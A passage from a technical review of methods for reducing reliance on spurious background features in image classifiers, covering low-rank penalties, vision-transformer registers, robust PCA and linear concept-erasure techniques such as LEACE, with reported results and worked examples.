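| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Mean AUC | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert | Mean AUC | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| COVIDx | Accuracy | 95.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 97.0 |

Two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, also gained 0.4 points on ChestX-ray14. The gains are consistent but small. COVIDx has only 400 test images, so 1.7 points is about seven images. On CheXpert, results for individual conditions changed more than the averages, in both directions. With ViT-S, LRFL raised the AUC for an enlarged heart from 81.8% to 86.3% but lowered it for lung consolidation from 93.5% to 90.9%.

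Extra training does not seem to explain the improvement. Further fine-tuning without the penalty left ViT-B at 83.0% on ChestX-ray14 and ViT-S at 82.3%. The paper gives different lengths for this control, but reports that 150 additional epochs barely improved any baseline.

Less overfitting could explain LRFL's gains without any change in how the model treats backgrounds. LRFL raised ViT-B's AUC by 1.05 points with 5% of the ChestX-ray14 training data, but by only 0.11 points with half the data. Adding artificial X-rays to ordinary training helped about as much as LRFL, bringing ViT-B to 97.0% on COVIDx and 89.9% on CheXpert.

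### Evidence about the background of an X-ray

Heatmaps are the most visible evidence that LRFL suppresses backgrounds. Wang and colleagues made them with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which parts of an image raised a class's score. With LRFL, the heatmaps usually concentrate more inside the box that marks the disease. To measure this, Wang and colleagues turned ViT-S heatmaps into predicted boxes. Average precision rose from 18.0% to 28.5% under a lenient standard for overlap, but only from 4.7% to 5.2% under a stricter one, so the heatmaps came closer to the disease without outlining it well.

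Wang and colleagues also blacked out everything outside the disease box and measured how far the features moved. If a model doesn't depend on the background, its features should move little. For ViT-S, the distance fell from 0.703 to 0.635 with LRFL, as they had predicted. For ViT-B, it rose from 0.564 to 0.663, which contradicts their conclusion that LRFL makes features less dependent on the background. Even the favourable result is hard to interpret, because an X-ray that is black except for one rectangle looks unlike anything in the training data.

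The reported results include no test on images from a hospital left out of the training data, so they do not show whether LRFL removes the hospital and scanner shortcuts that matter most in practice.

### SVD-ViT

Singular directions can also describe the contents of a single image. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. Its attention layers update every token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. An additional classification token corresponds to no patch, and the head usually predicts the label from it. Because attention spans the whole image, this token can incorporate information from the background as easily as from the object.

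*SVD-ViT* (Murata and Hotta, 2026) replaces the classification token with tokens built from singular vectors. Murata and Hotta hypothesize that an object varies more in feature space than its background does, so the object should dominate the leading singular directions.

1. Between two layers of the network, it arranges the tokens of one image as the rows of a matrix X and finds the eight leading left singular vectors, the columns of U. Each vector assigns one weight to every patch, so it can be drawn as a heatmap.
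2. It computes UᵀX, which gives eight new tokens. Each is a weighted sum of all the old ones.
3. It normalises the new tokens and puts them in place of the classification token. The remaining layers process them together with the patches.
4. It averages the eight tokens after the last layer and passes the result to the head.

Because X = UΣVᵀ, the product UᵀX equals ΣVᵀ, so each new token is a direction in feature space multiplied by its singular value. The normalisation then removes that factor, so the singular values determine which directions are kept but not how heavily each is weighted. The patches also remain available, so later layers can still use the background.

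Murata and Hotta fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B on five datasets. They tried the basic method and three versions with extra modules, each at three positions in the network. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among these twelve variants.

| Dataset | Ordinary ViT-B | Lowest SVD-ViT | Highest SVD-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 84.50 | 85.40 | 87.02 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 77.86 | 77.74 | 80.68 |
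| Stanford Cars | 89.03 | 88.22 | 89.85 |
| Food-101 | 89.68 | 89.56 | 90.07 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 86.88 | 86.83 | 88.05 |

The result on CUB is the most convincing because all twelve variants beat the baseline. An ordinary network with eight classification tokens reached only 84.64%, so having more tokens does not explain the improvement. On the other four datasets, at least one variant did slightly worse than the baseline, so reporting only the best of twelve overstates the typical gain.

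The layer after which the method is applied also matters. On CUB, the basic method reached 86.74% after layer 11 but only 42.18% after layer 12, the last layer. Murata and Hotta suggest that, after layer 12, the head receives features it was not built for. The arbitrary signs of singular vectors may also contribute. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged, so the calculation can return either version. After layer 12, the method averages the new tokens directly, without another layer to adjust them first, and two images of the same species can give quite different results.

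None of these datasets tests the model on images with changed backgrounds, so a higher score on CUB could come from better use of small details, such as the beak, while the model relies on the background as much as before.

Murata and Hotta also found exceptions to their hypothesis. When the background is complex, it can vary more than the object and dominate the leading singular vectors. In deeper layers, some of the leading vectors show isolated spikes that do not follow the shape of the bird. Two of their extra modules were meant to address this, one by learning how to mix the eight singular vectors and the other by learning where to search for them, but neither helped consistently.

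### High-norm artefact tokens

The spikes come from tokens whose vectors are much longer than the rest, and a few of these tokens are enough to dominate the decomposition. Suppose 194 ordinary patches have vectors of length 1 and two artefact patches have vectors of length 10 that point the same way. The squared lengths of the two artefact vectors sum to 200, compared with 194 for the ordinary ones, so the artefacts determine the leading direction whatever the picture shows.

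In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2024) found high-norm tokens in several families of vision transformers, mainly in background areas with little detail. They concluded that the network reuses these patches for internal computation. According to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), their cutoff for a high norm in the largest DINOv2 model was a vector length of 150.

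Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, tested what the tokens contain. In the largest DINOv2 model, a linear probe on an ordinary token identified the patch's position 45.5% of the time, but only 7.6% of the time on a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. They were better for naming the main object, as classifiers trained on one token per image showed:

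| Model | Classification token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 81.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |

A token at the position of a blank wall can hold information about the dog in front of the wall, so deleting background tokens may also delete information about the object. This also makes heatmaps such as those for LRFL harder to interpret, because a bright spot in the background of a vision transformer's heatmap does not necessarily mean that the model used the background's appearance.

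Darcet and colleagues had linked the artefacts to large models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small ones. Some models, including the original DINO, don't have them. The cause is still unknown.

### Registers and other remedies

Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to train the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch. The network can then use the registers for its internal computation instead of the patch tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps. Registers also made DINOv2 slightly more accurate on ImageNet at all four model sizes. The largest model scored 87.3% with registers and 86.9% without.

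Adding registers normally requires retraining the model. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues avoid this. They found that a small set of neurons produces the high norms in models such as CLIP and DINOv2, so they move those neurons' activity to an added, untrained token when the model runs. Most models discard their registers at the end, but *VGGT-$\Omega$* (2026) uses them to exchange information between several images of a scene and keeps them for later tasks.

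Moving the high norms into registers does not make the classification token match the object better. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch with features most similar to the classification token fell inside the object's bounding box. It did in 68.4% of images for a convolutional ResNet, but in only 42.7% for a vision transformer. Adding registers to the transformer removed the high norms but left the figure about the same, at 41.5%.

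Shi, Yu and Yang describe this as using background patches as shortcuts. In their masking experiment, accuracy barely changed when they hid the half of the image's patches most similar to the classification token, but fell sharply when they hid the least similar patches instead. The network needed the object's pixels, even though it stored much of its information about the object in background tokens. These are therefore not spurious features in the usual sense.

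They trace this behaviour to image-level labels, which do not indicate where the object is, and to attention across the whole image. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer put the best-matching patch inside the box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

Their own remedy, LaSt-ViT, avoids that loss by changing how the network forms its final image features. It smooths each patch's feature vector and measures how much each entry changes. For each entry, it then averages the values from the patches where that entry changes least, on the assumption that these patches usually show the object. Training with this rule removed the high norms and raised the share inside the box from 42.7% to 55.1% for the ordinary vision transformer and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO.

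Classification changed much less than localisation. One supervised model located the object in 32.1% of images from a standard photograph collection when it averaged the 7 most stable of 49 patches, compared with 15.8% when it averaged all 49. Its ImageNet accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 64.8% and 64.9%.

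## When low rank preserves the background

The argument for ERM-NU assumes that background features correlate less with the label than object features do, so that a network whose features span few directions drops the background first. But *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022) found that stronger spurious correlations gave networks features of lower effective rank, and that lowering the rank further with a penalty made the networks more biased.

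### Correlation and effective rank

Park and colleagues built training sets in which they controlled the strength of the correlation. Their coloured digits are handwritten numerals, each with a usual background colour. In their corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each class has a usual type of image corruption. They varied the share of training images that follow these pairings and measured the effective rank of the features just before the head.

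Effective rank fell as the share rose, in both convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. On the coloured digits, the few strongest directions kept or gained relative strength, while the many weaker ones weakened much faster. The nuclear norm, here divided by the number of features, showed no such trend. Accuracy is measured on test images without the correlation.

| Training images that follow the pairing | Digits: accuracy | Digits: nuclear norm | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: nuclear norm |
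|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 99.9% | 2.47 | 78.7% | 7.12 |
| 95% | 88.3% | 2.56 | 46.2% | 5.92 |
| 98% | 68.1% | 2.56 | 34.2% | 6.34 |
| 99% | 36.2% | 2.59 | 26.8% | 6.54 |
| 99.5% | 13.6% | 2.46 | 20.9% | 6.51 |

The link between bias and effective rank may be partly arithmetic. In the made-up bird matrix, scene and bird are uncorrelated and the effective rank is 0.76. If the scene matches the bird in 95% of images, the effective rank falls to 0.59, and at 100% it falls to 0.30, even though each feature still measures the same thing. A low effective rank on correlated images can therefore come from the images as much as from the network, so experiments that change the rank while keeping the training images fixed are better evidence.

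### The rank loss

For those experiments, Park and colleagues centred each feature over a batch, computed the correlation Cᵢⱼ between every pair of features, and added this term to the training loss with a weight λ:

rank loss = − Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

Minimising the rank loss favours redundant features. With d features, the loss reaches its minimum of −d(d − 1) when every pair is perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, and the centred feature matrix then has rank one. The loss is 0 for the balanced bird matrix. When the scene matches the bird in 95% of images, their correlation is 0.9 and the loss is −2 × 0.9² = −1.62, compared with a minimum of −6.

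Correlations ignore scale, so a network can't lower this loss by shrinking its features, the way it can lower the nuclear norm. The rank loss is still only a proxy for rank, because rotating the features so that every coordinate contains some of the scene makes all the coordinates correlate but leaves the singular values unchanged.

As λ grew, accuracy on the exceptions (images that break the pairing) fell quickly for the coloured digits and the corrupted photographs, while accuracy on the other images fell much less. A pretrained ResNet-50 showed the same pattern on Waterbirds.

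The result hardest to reconcile with the theory behind ERM-NU comes from a weaker correlation between colour and label. When only 60% of the training digits had their usual colour, an ordinary network scored 99.5% on matching images and 97.8% on exceptions. A network trained with the rank loss at λ = 50 scored 96.3% and 38.2%. The penalty made the network rely more on colour, even though shape predicts a digit's label far better.

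Park and colleagues also trained decoders to rebuild images of exceptions from frozen features. The decoders recovered both the digit and the colour from the features of an ordinary biased network. With the rank loss, they recovered the colour but blurred the digit, and often drew the digit that usually has that colour. The penalty had therefore weakened shape information in the representation, so retraining the head could not easily restore it.

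Another of their experiments suggests that a feature's simplicity matters more than whether it belongs to the background. They pasted digits on top of photographs and trained encoders with SimCLR, which needs no labels and teaches a network to give altered copies of the same image similar features. The rank loss made the digit easier to read from the features, relative to the object in the photograph. The simple feature here was the digit in the foreground, and low rank preserved it.

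### Using the biased model to find exceptions

Park and colleagues put the harmful penalty to use in a method called DeFund:

1. Train two encoders on the same images without labels, one of them with the rank loss.
2. Train a linear head on the biased encoder and collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a classifier on the other encoder, giving the collected images extra weight.

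The method relies on the biased model misclassifying the exceptions. An ordinary network memorises many of them, so few of them appear among its errors. The next table, from supervised training, gives precision (the share of misclassified images that are exceptions) and recall (the share of exceptions that the model misclassifies).

| Training set | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Rank loss: precision | Rank loss: recall |
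|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 85.6% | 19.8% | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 0.06% | 71.4% | 51.4% |
| Waterbirds | 37.8% | 11.7% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Chest X-rays from two sources | 52.2% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 70.4% |

Waterbirds has about 240 exceptions among its training images, so the rank-penalised model flagged about 240 images, and about 130 of them were exceptions. Just Train Twice, an earlier method that also upweights a first model's errors, reached 49.0% precision and 48.8% recall. Park and colleagues left Waterbirds out of their tests of DeFund because the SimCLR encoders were already insensitive to its backgrounds.

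The DeFund tests used photographs of faces, with either gender as the label and age as the spurious feature, or heavy makeup as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Age and gender are not background features, but the comparison isolates what each step adds. The figures are accuracy on exceptions.

| Training | Gender, with age spurious | Makeup, with gender spurious |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 36.4% | 46.9% |
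| SimCLR with the rank loss | 26.6% | 43.9% |
| SimCLR, upweighting its own errors | 53.0% | 50.1% |
| DeFund with a nuclear-norm penalty instead | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| DeFund | 59.5% | 58.4% |

Most of the gain came from upweighting on the first task and from the rank loss on the second. A nuclear-norm penalty in place of the rank loss performed barely better than using no biased model, so the nuclear norm seems to amplify bias much less. The absolute figures are optimistic because Park and colleagues selected models by test accuracy on the exceptions.

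The X-ray experiment is closer to a practical case. Most of the pneumonia images came from one collection and most of the images without findings from another, so the source predicted the diagnosis in 90% of training images. The rank loss raised accuracy on images that followed this pattern from 95.2% to 96.6%, but lowered it on exceptions from 29.8% to 17.1%. Upweighting the biased model's errors then gave 56.8% on exceptions, compared with 50.4% for EnD, which uses source labels. The low-rank X-ray classifiers in the previous section were not tested on such exceptions.

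Raising the rank does not reverse the harm. When Park and colleagues pushed SimCLR features to be uncorrelated, the representation did not become less biased.

### When the nuisance is the low-rank part

Some methods for separating objects from backgrounds start from the assumption that the background has low rank, and discard the low-rank part. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, split a data matrix M into a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S, in which most entries are zero:

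minimise: ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M

Here ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and λ is 1 divided by the square root of M's larger dimension. Candès and colleagues proved that this recovers both parts exactly, with high probability, if the singular vectors of L are spread over many entries, the nonzero entries of S fall in random places, and the rank of L and the number of nonzero entries in S are not too large.

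"Robust Principal Component Analysis?" splits a data matrix into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S. In one experiment, the columns were 200 frames from a fixed camera in an airport, each with 25,344 pixel values. The terminal looks almost the same in every frame, so it ended up in L, while walking passengers ended up in S. One person who never moved stayed in L with the building. In another experiment, the columns were 58 photographs of one face under different lighting. There, L contained the face, and S contained shadows and highlights. L captures whatever repeats across the columns, so the user has to know whether that is the nuisance or the signal.

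The part that isn't low-rank must also fit the method's assumptions about it. In *Nuclear Diffusion Models for Low-Rank Background Suppression in Videos*, Stevens, Nolan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove haze from ultrasound videos of the heart. Heart tissue is too complex to count as sparse, so robust principal component analysis removed some of it with the haze. They kept the nuclear-norm penalty on the haze but replaced the sparsity assumption with a generative model trained on clean images, which preserved the tissue better.

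*Efficient Differentiable Approximation of Generalized Low-rank Regularization* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also separates moving objects from a low-rank video background. Like the truncated nuclear norm, its preferred penalties spare the large singular values, which in a classifier's features may correspond to the background.

### Common-Specific Decomposition

For photographs from different places, the nuisance can be low-rank in another matrix, which holds a separate classifier for each training domain. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2020) assumes that object features predict the label in the same way in every domain, while the relation between nuisance features and the label changes.

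Suppose the best weights on object and background are (1, 0.8) in one domain and (1, −0.2) in another. Their average, (1, 0.3), still uses the background, because the background helps on average. The two sets of weights differ by (0, 1), the direction that varies between domains. Removing that direction from the average leaves (1, 0), which uses only the object.

Common-Specific Decomposition (CSD) does this during training. The head for domain i is

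wᵢ = w_c + W_sγᵢ

where w_c is common to all domains, the k columns of W_s are directions that vary between domains, and γᵢ says how much of each direction domain i uses. One loss trains the combined head, a second trains w_c alone, and a penalty keeps w_c at right angles to W_s. After training, CSD discards W_s and γᵢ. The penalty on angles matters because, without it, many different choices of w_c produce the same domain classifiers. On handwriting from 76 writers, Piratla and colleagues measured 85.5% accuracy on new writers for ordinary training, 85.8% for CSD without the penalty and 87.3% for the full method.

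Choosing k, the number of discarded directions, also involves a trade-off. With k = 0, w_c is the average classifier, which suppresses random noise but keeps any nuisance that helps on average. A large k removes more nuisance but makes the estimate of w_c noisier. On speech from 50 speakers, accuracy was 72.6% with k = 0, 74.1% with k = 1 and 72.3% with k = 24.

On PACS, CSD raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy from 79.0% to 81.4%. Most of the gain came from sketches, which rose from 67.7% to 76.7%, while photographs fell from 95.7% to 94.1%. CSD needs domain labels, and it can only remove what varies among the training domains. If water accompanied 95% of waterbirds at every site, each site's classifier would use water equally, and CSD would keep it.

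### Raising the nuclear norm of the predictions

*Towards Discriminability and Diversity* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2020) maximises a nuclear norm, whereas ERM-NU minimises one. Its matrix A has one row per image and one column per class, and each row holds predicted probabilities that sum to 1. The paper uses this maximisation to adapt a classifier to unlabelled images from a new domain.

With two images and two classes, the nuclear norm of the prediction matrix A is √2, or about 1.41, if the classifier confidently puts both images in the same class, and 2 if it confidently puts them in different classes. Minimising the entropy of each prediction, a common alternative, rewards confidence but scores both outcomes equally, so it can push images from rare classes into common ones. Maximising the nuclear norm rewards both confidence and variety in the predicted classes.

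On Office-Home, a ResNet-50 averaged 46.1% accuracy without adaptation, 64.5% with entropy minimisation and 67.9% with the nuclear norm. The difference between the two methods was larger on animal photographs that included ten classes with no labelled examples. Accuracy on those classes was 7.2% with entropy minimisation and 39.7% with the nuclear norm. Neither test changes backgrounds independently of objects, so the gains do not show that the nuclear norm suppresses background features. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) still includes the nuclear norm method among common adaptation methods.

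This does not contradict ERM-NU, because a network can have low-rank features and high-rank predictions. For example, Office-Home has 65 classes, and 65 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 feature directions are enough to give every class its own confident prediction.

### The spectra of rare groups

Singular values computed over a whole dataset can also hide differences between its groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes pretrained models on two text datasets, a dataset of celebrity faces, and Waterbirds, after correcting for unequal class sizes where necessary. For each group, defined as a combination of class and spurious feature, it computes the covariance matrix of the features. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix measures how widely the group's examples spread along the direction in which they vary most.

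Within each class, the rare group had a larger top eigenvalue than the common group in every training run except one on the faces. Comparisons across classes were less consistent, and the group with the largest eigenvalue did not always have the lowest accuracy. However, the class with the largest ratio between its two groups' eigenvalues usually also had the largest accuracy gap between them.

A dataset can therefore have low effective rank overall even when the features of a rare group are widely scattered. Such a group may have little effect on a penalty computed on batches. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so about two in three random batches of 32 contain none. LaBonte and colleagues measured these spectra without altering them, so it is still unknown whether reducing the scatter would improve accuracy.

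### Which features survive

Low rank can favour the background even when the object as a whole is almost as informative. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of training images, and each of three object parts, such as beak, feet and plumage, agrees in 85%. Suppose also that all four are independent given the label. A classifier that can keep only one of these four coordinates gets the best training accuracy by keeping the background. On balanced scenes, where the background agrees with the label half the time, its accuracy is 50%.

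With all four coordinates, the best classifier is a weighted vote. The background has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and each part has a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, so the vote follows the background unless all three parts disagree with it. On balanced scenes, the vote is correct 99.7% of the time when the background indicates the correct class and 61.4% of the time when it doesn't, which averages to 80.5%. The first four rows below show the best choice in training for each number of coordinates.

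| Coordinates kept | Training images | Balanced scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Background and one part | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Background and two parts | 96.5% | 85.0% |
| Background and three parts | 97.8% | 80.5% |
| Three parts without the background | 93.9% | 93.9% |

Keeping more coordinates helps overall, though not at every step. Two parts that agree can outweigh the background, but with three parts, all three must agree. Training doesn't reach the last row under any limit on the number of coordinates, because the background is always worth more than any single part. If one object coordinate agreed with the label in 97% of images, a limit of one would select it, and accuracy would be 97% on both kinds of images. ERM-NU's theory assumes this situation.

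Real networks can blend all four coordinates into one direction, so a rank limit alone need not exclude any of them. A strong penalty on the size of the scores still favours the background. If the score is a weighted sum, the best weight for each coordinate when scores are very small is proportional to its average agreement with the label (+1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement) divided by the variance of that agreement. The relative weights are 0.9/0.19 = 4.74 for the background and 0.7/0.51 = 1.37 for each part. The three parts' weights add up to 4.12, less than the background's, so the background determines every prediction and accuracy on balanced scenes is 50%. As the penalty weakens, the weights approach those of the optimal vote and accuracy returns to 80.5%.

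The example gives all features the same size, but a scene may produce larger feature values than an object. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses this for regularised linear regression. In that setting, reliance on a spurious feature depends on the regularisation strength, how closely the feature correlates with the object features, and the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, which is used to measure its simplicity. The strength that minimises ordinary test loss lies in a range where this reliance is positive and grows with regularisation. Tuning the regularisation strength on images that resemble the training set may therefore select a harmful value.

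The outcome therefore depends on how strongly individual directions correlate with the label, relative to one another. A digit's shape predicts its label almost perfectly but takes several directions to describe, while a background colour is much simpler. This would explain why Park and colleagues' penalty favoured colour even when colour predicted the label correctly only 60% of the time. Their penalty also pushes features towards a single direction, whereas ERM-NU applies a mild nuclear-norm penalty to pretrained features.

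The effect of low rank also depends on which matrix is constrained. A low-rank penalty on features keeps whatever predicts the label with the least total strength, so it suits objects that one or two strong directions can identify. Robust principal component analysis removes backgrounds that repeat across frames, and CSD removes background directions whose relation to the label changes between domains. A strong low-rank penalty on features is most likely to keep the background in datasets like Waterbirds, where the scene is a simple cue that usually matches the label and each bird class covers many species.

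## Projecting out a background direction after training

A low-rank penalty keeps directions that are strong or that help with the label, and the background can be both. If some images have background labels, one can instead estimate the background direction and delete it from the features of a finished network. For a unit vector v, the edited features are

z′ = z − ⟨z, v⟩v

Projecting out several perpendicular unit vectors, stored as the columns of a matrix V, turns a feature vector z into z′ = (I − VVᵀ)z. In the made-up bird matrix, this can remove the scene and leave the bird unchanged, which no nuclear-norm threshold could do.

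The projection leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. For a fixed head, projecting the features gives the same output as projecting the head's weights, because ⟨w, z′⟩ = ⟨w − ⟨w, v⟩v, z⟩. The choice matters only when someone trains a new head or a probe on the features. Estimating v is the difficult part.

### Pooled and within-class differences

Suppose that features have an object axis x and a background axis b. Each value is +1 or −1, the classes are equally common, and the two values agree in 95% of training images. The simplest estimate of the background direction subtracts the average features of land images from those of water images. Since 95% of water images show waterbirds, their average object value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. On land it is −0.9. The difference is therefore (1.8, 2), which points almost as much along the object axis as along the background axis. Projecting it out leaves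 a single coordinate:

0.743x − 0.669b

After the projection, the background still has an effect, but its sign is reversed. A waterbird on water now has a value of 0.07, and a waterbird on land has 1.41. Both are positive, so a classifier could still name every bird correctly, but images of birds on their usual backgrounds have almost no margin for error.

Taking the difference within each class avoids this. Subtracting the average for birds on land from the average for birds on water gives (0, 2) for both waterbirds and landbirds, and projecting out that direction leaves x unchanged. The direction that Fel and colleagues computed from birds pasted onto both land and water has the same advantage, because every bird contributes equally to both averages. This subtraction isn't possible with the Waterbirds-100% training images, because no class appears on both backgrounds.

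A third option is to train a linear probe to predict the background and use its weights as the direction. We can compare the three by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each axis and fitting a linear classifier to the training mix by least squares.

| Direction removed | Score that remains | Ordinary images | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890x + 0.455b | 99.6% | 80.8% |
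| Pooled difference | 0.743x − 0.669b | 55.9% | 99.8% |
| Least-squares probe | 0.890x − 0.455b | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| Within-class difference | x | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The probe gives some weight to the object features because their values, though noisy, are further evidence about the scene. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the background features alone separate the scenes perfectly. The probe in the proof is fitted to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two scenes. Take the widest-gap boundary that uses background features alone. If the object features also separate the scenes among the images closest to it, giving them some weight widens the gap.

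Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the procedure, training a new probe after each projection until none can predict the attribute. In the two-axis example, a second round would delete the only remaining coordinate. Kumar and colleagues observed similar damage in text classifiers. INLP removed more task information as the correlation between the attribute and the label increased, until some classifiers performed at chance.

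In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) train an object probe and a background probe together and require their directions to be perpendicular. In the two-axis example, this stops each probe from slanting towards the other. The method repeats this step to find further directions and uses statistical tests to determine when to stop. On Waterbirds and two other datasets, it separated the task from the spurious feature better than earlier projection methods. Its main assumption is that the two sets of directions are perpendicular, or at least that large perpendicular parts of them are enough to predict each label.

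### What LEACE guarantees

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) comes with a proof that it removes an attribute in one specific sense. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, show that two conditions are equivalent:

- The average feature vector is the same for every value of the attribute.
- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers.

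LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible in mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[z])

Here W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and P projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with the attribute. Because of the rescaling, the result is an oblique projection, which need not move points at right angles to the space they land in. Without noise, LEACE turns the example's (x, b) into (x − 0.9b, 0), a mean squared change of 1.81, compared with 1.90 for the perpendicular projection.

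The remaining coordinate, x − 0.9b, is a rescaled version of 0.743x − 0.669b, so LEACE reverses the background's sign just as the pooled difference does. Water images now have values of 0.1 and −1.9, and land images have −0.1 and 1.9. The averages are equal, as promised, but the background is still recoverable in other ways:

- A nonlinear classifier can identify the scene exactly, because each of the four values belongs to one scene.
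- Among waterbirds alone, a single threshold between 0.1 and 1.9 separates water from land.
- The sign of the coordinate matches the scene in 95% of training images, because it gives the bird's class. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so this does not contradict the theorem.

The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the projection. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on new images. They applied it to features of celebrity faces from four pretrained models, using 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to erase. Linear probes recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of only 54% to 55%, depending on the model, but small neural networks reached 86% to 90%.

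A linear head cannot use purely nonlinear information, but retraining one can still restore some of the bias. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the features of BERT, a language model, and then predicted people's professions from their biographies. Erasing gender reduced the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased features raised the difference to 0.158 and improved accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%. They also apply LEACE at every layer of a language model, rather than only to the final features.

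### Protecting the task label

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a condition to LEACE. Its method, SPLICE, removes the features' covariance with the attribute but preserves their covariance with the label exactly. In the two-axis example, it multiplies x − 0.9b by about 5.3. Exceptions then have values of ±10 and ordinary images ±0.53, which restores the covariance with the label but leaves the background as influential as before.

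A theorem in the same paper explains why the choice of projection often makes no difference. If two projections delete the same directions, refitting a linear head without regularisation gives identical predictions, because the new head can undo any difference in scaling. SPLICE can help when the old head is kept or when the new one has a penalty on its weights. With such a penalty, SPLICE gave higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE on biographies and toxic comments, and its advantage grew as the attribute and the label became more correlated.

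He and colleagues show that this conflict has no linear solution. Suppose a linear score is higher on average for waterbirds than for landbirds, and its average depends only on the class. Because waterbirds are more common in water images, the score must also have a higher average there than in land images. LEACE makes those two averages equal, so any linear score that still separates the classes on average must depend on the background within at least one class. In the example, the classes differ by 2 within each scene, and moving a bird from land to water lowers the score by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

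Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the average features of the backgrounds within each class instead of across the whole dataset. It turns (x, b) into (x, 0.9x), which contains no information about the background beyond what can be predicted from the bird. Fitting it requires images of all four combinations of class and background, but it can be applied to new images without labels.

He and colleagues tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from one hospital. The task was to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung), and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat it. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. They wanted to protect privacy, but a tube is also a well-known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers. The figures come from RAD-DINO, a backbone pretrained on chest X-rays.

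| Measure on new patients | Original features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for pneumothorax, linear classifier | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Treated minus untreated pneumothorax, AUC points | +6.3 | −19.4 | +3.3 |
| AUC for the tube within diagnoses, linear probe | 82.2% | 60.6% | 62.4% |
| AUC for the tube within diagnoses, best probe | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

The second row shows the sign reversal from the worked example in real data. The classifier originally detected pneumothorax more easily when a tube was present, but after LEACE, a tube made detection much harder. TC-LEACE largely avoided this, but it hid the tube no better than LEACE did on new patients, probably partly because only about 100 training images showed a tube without pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions reliably. When He and colleagues fitted and tested the projection on the same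 images, linear probes for the tube fell to about 50% within each diagnosis with TC-LEACE, compared with 56% and 53% with LEACE.

On the face images, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the task and the attribute were strongly correlated. Averaged over all 85 pairs, most of them weakly correlated, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) also try to erase nonlinear traces. They repeatedly train a small neural network to predict the attribute, then move each image's features in the direction that most reduces that prediction. They restrict each move to directions in which the features of similar images naturally vary, so that less unrelated information changes. Their best version applies LEACE first.

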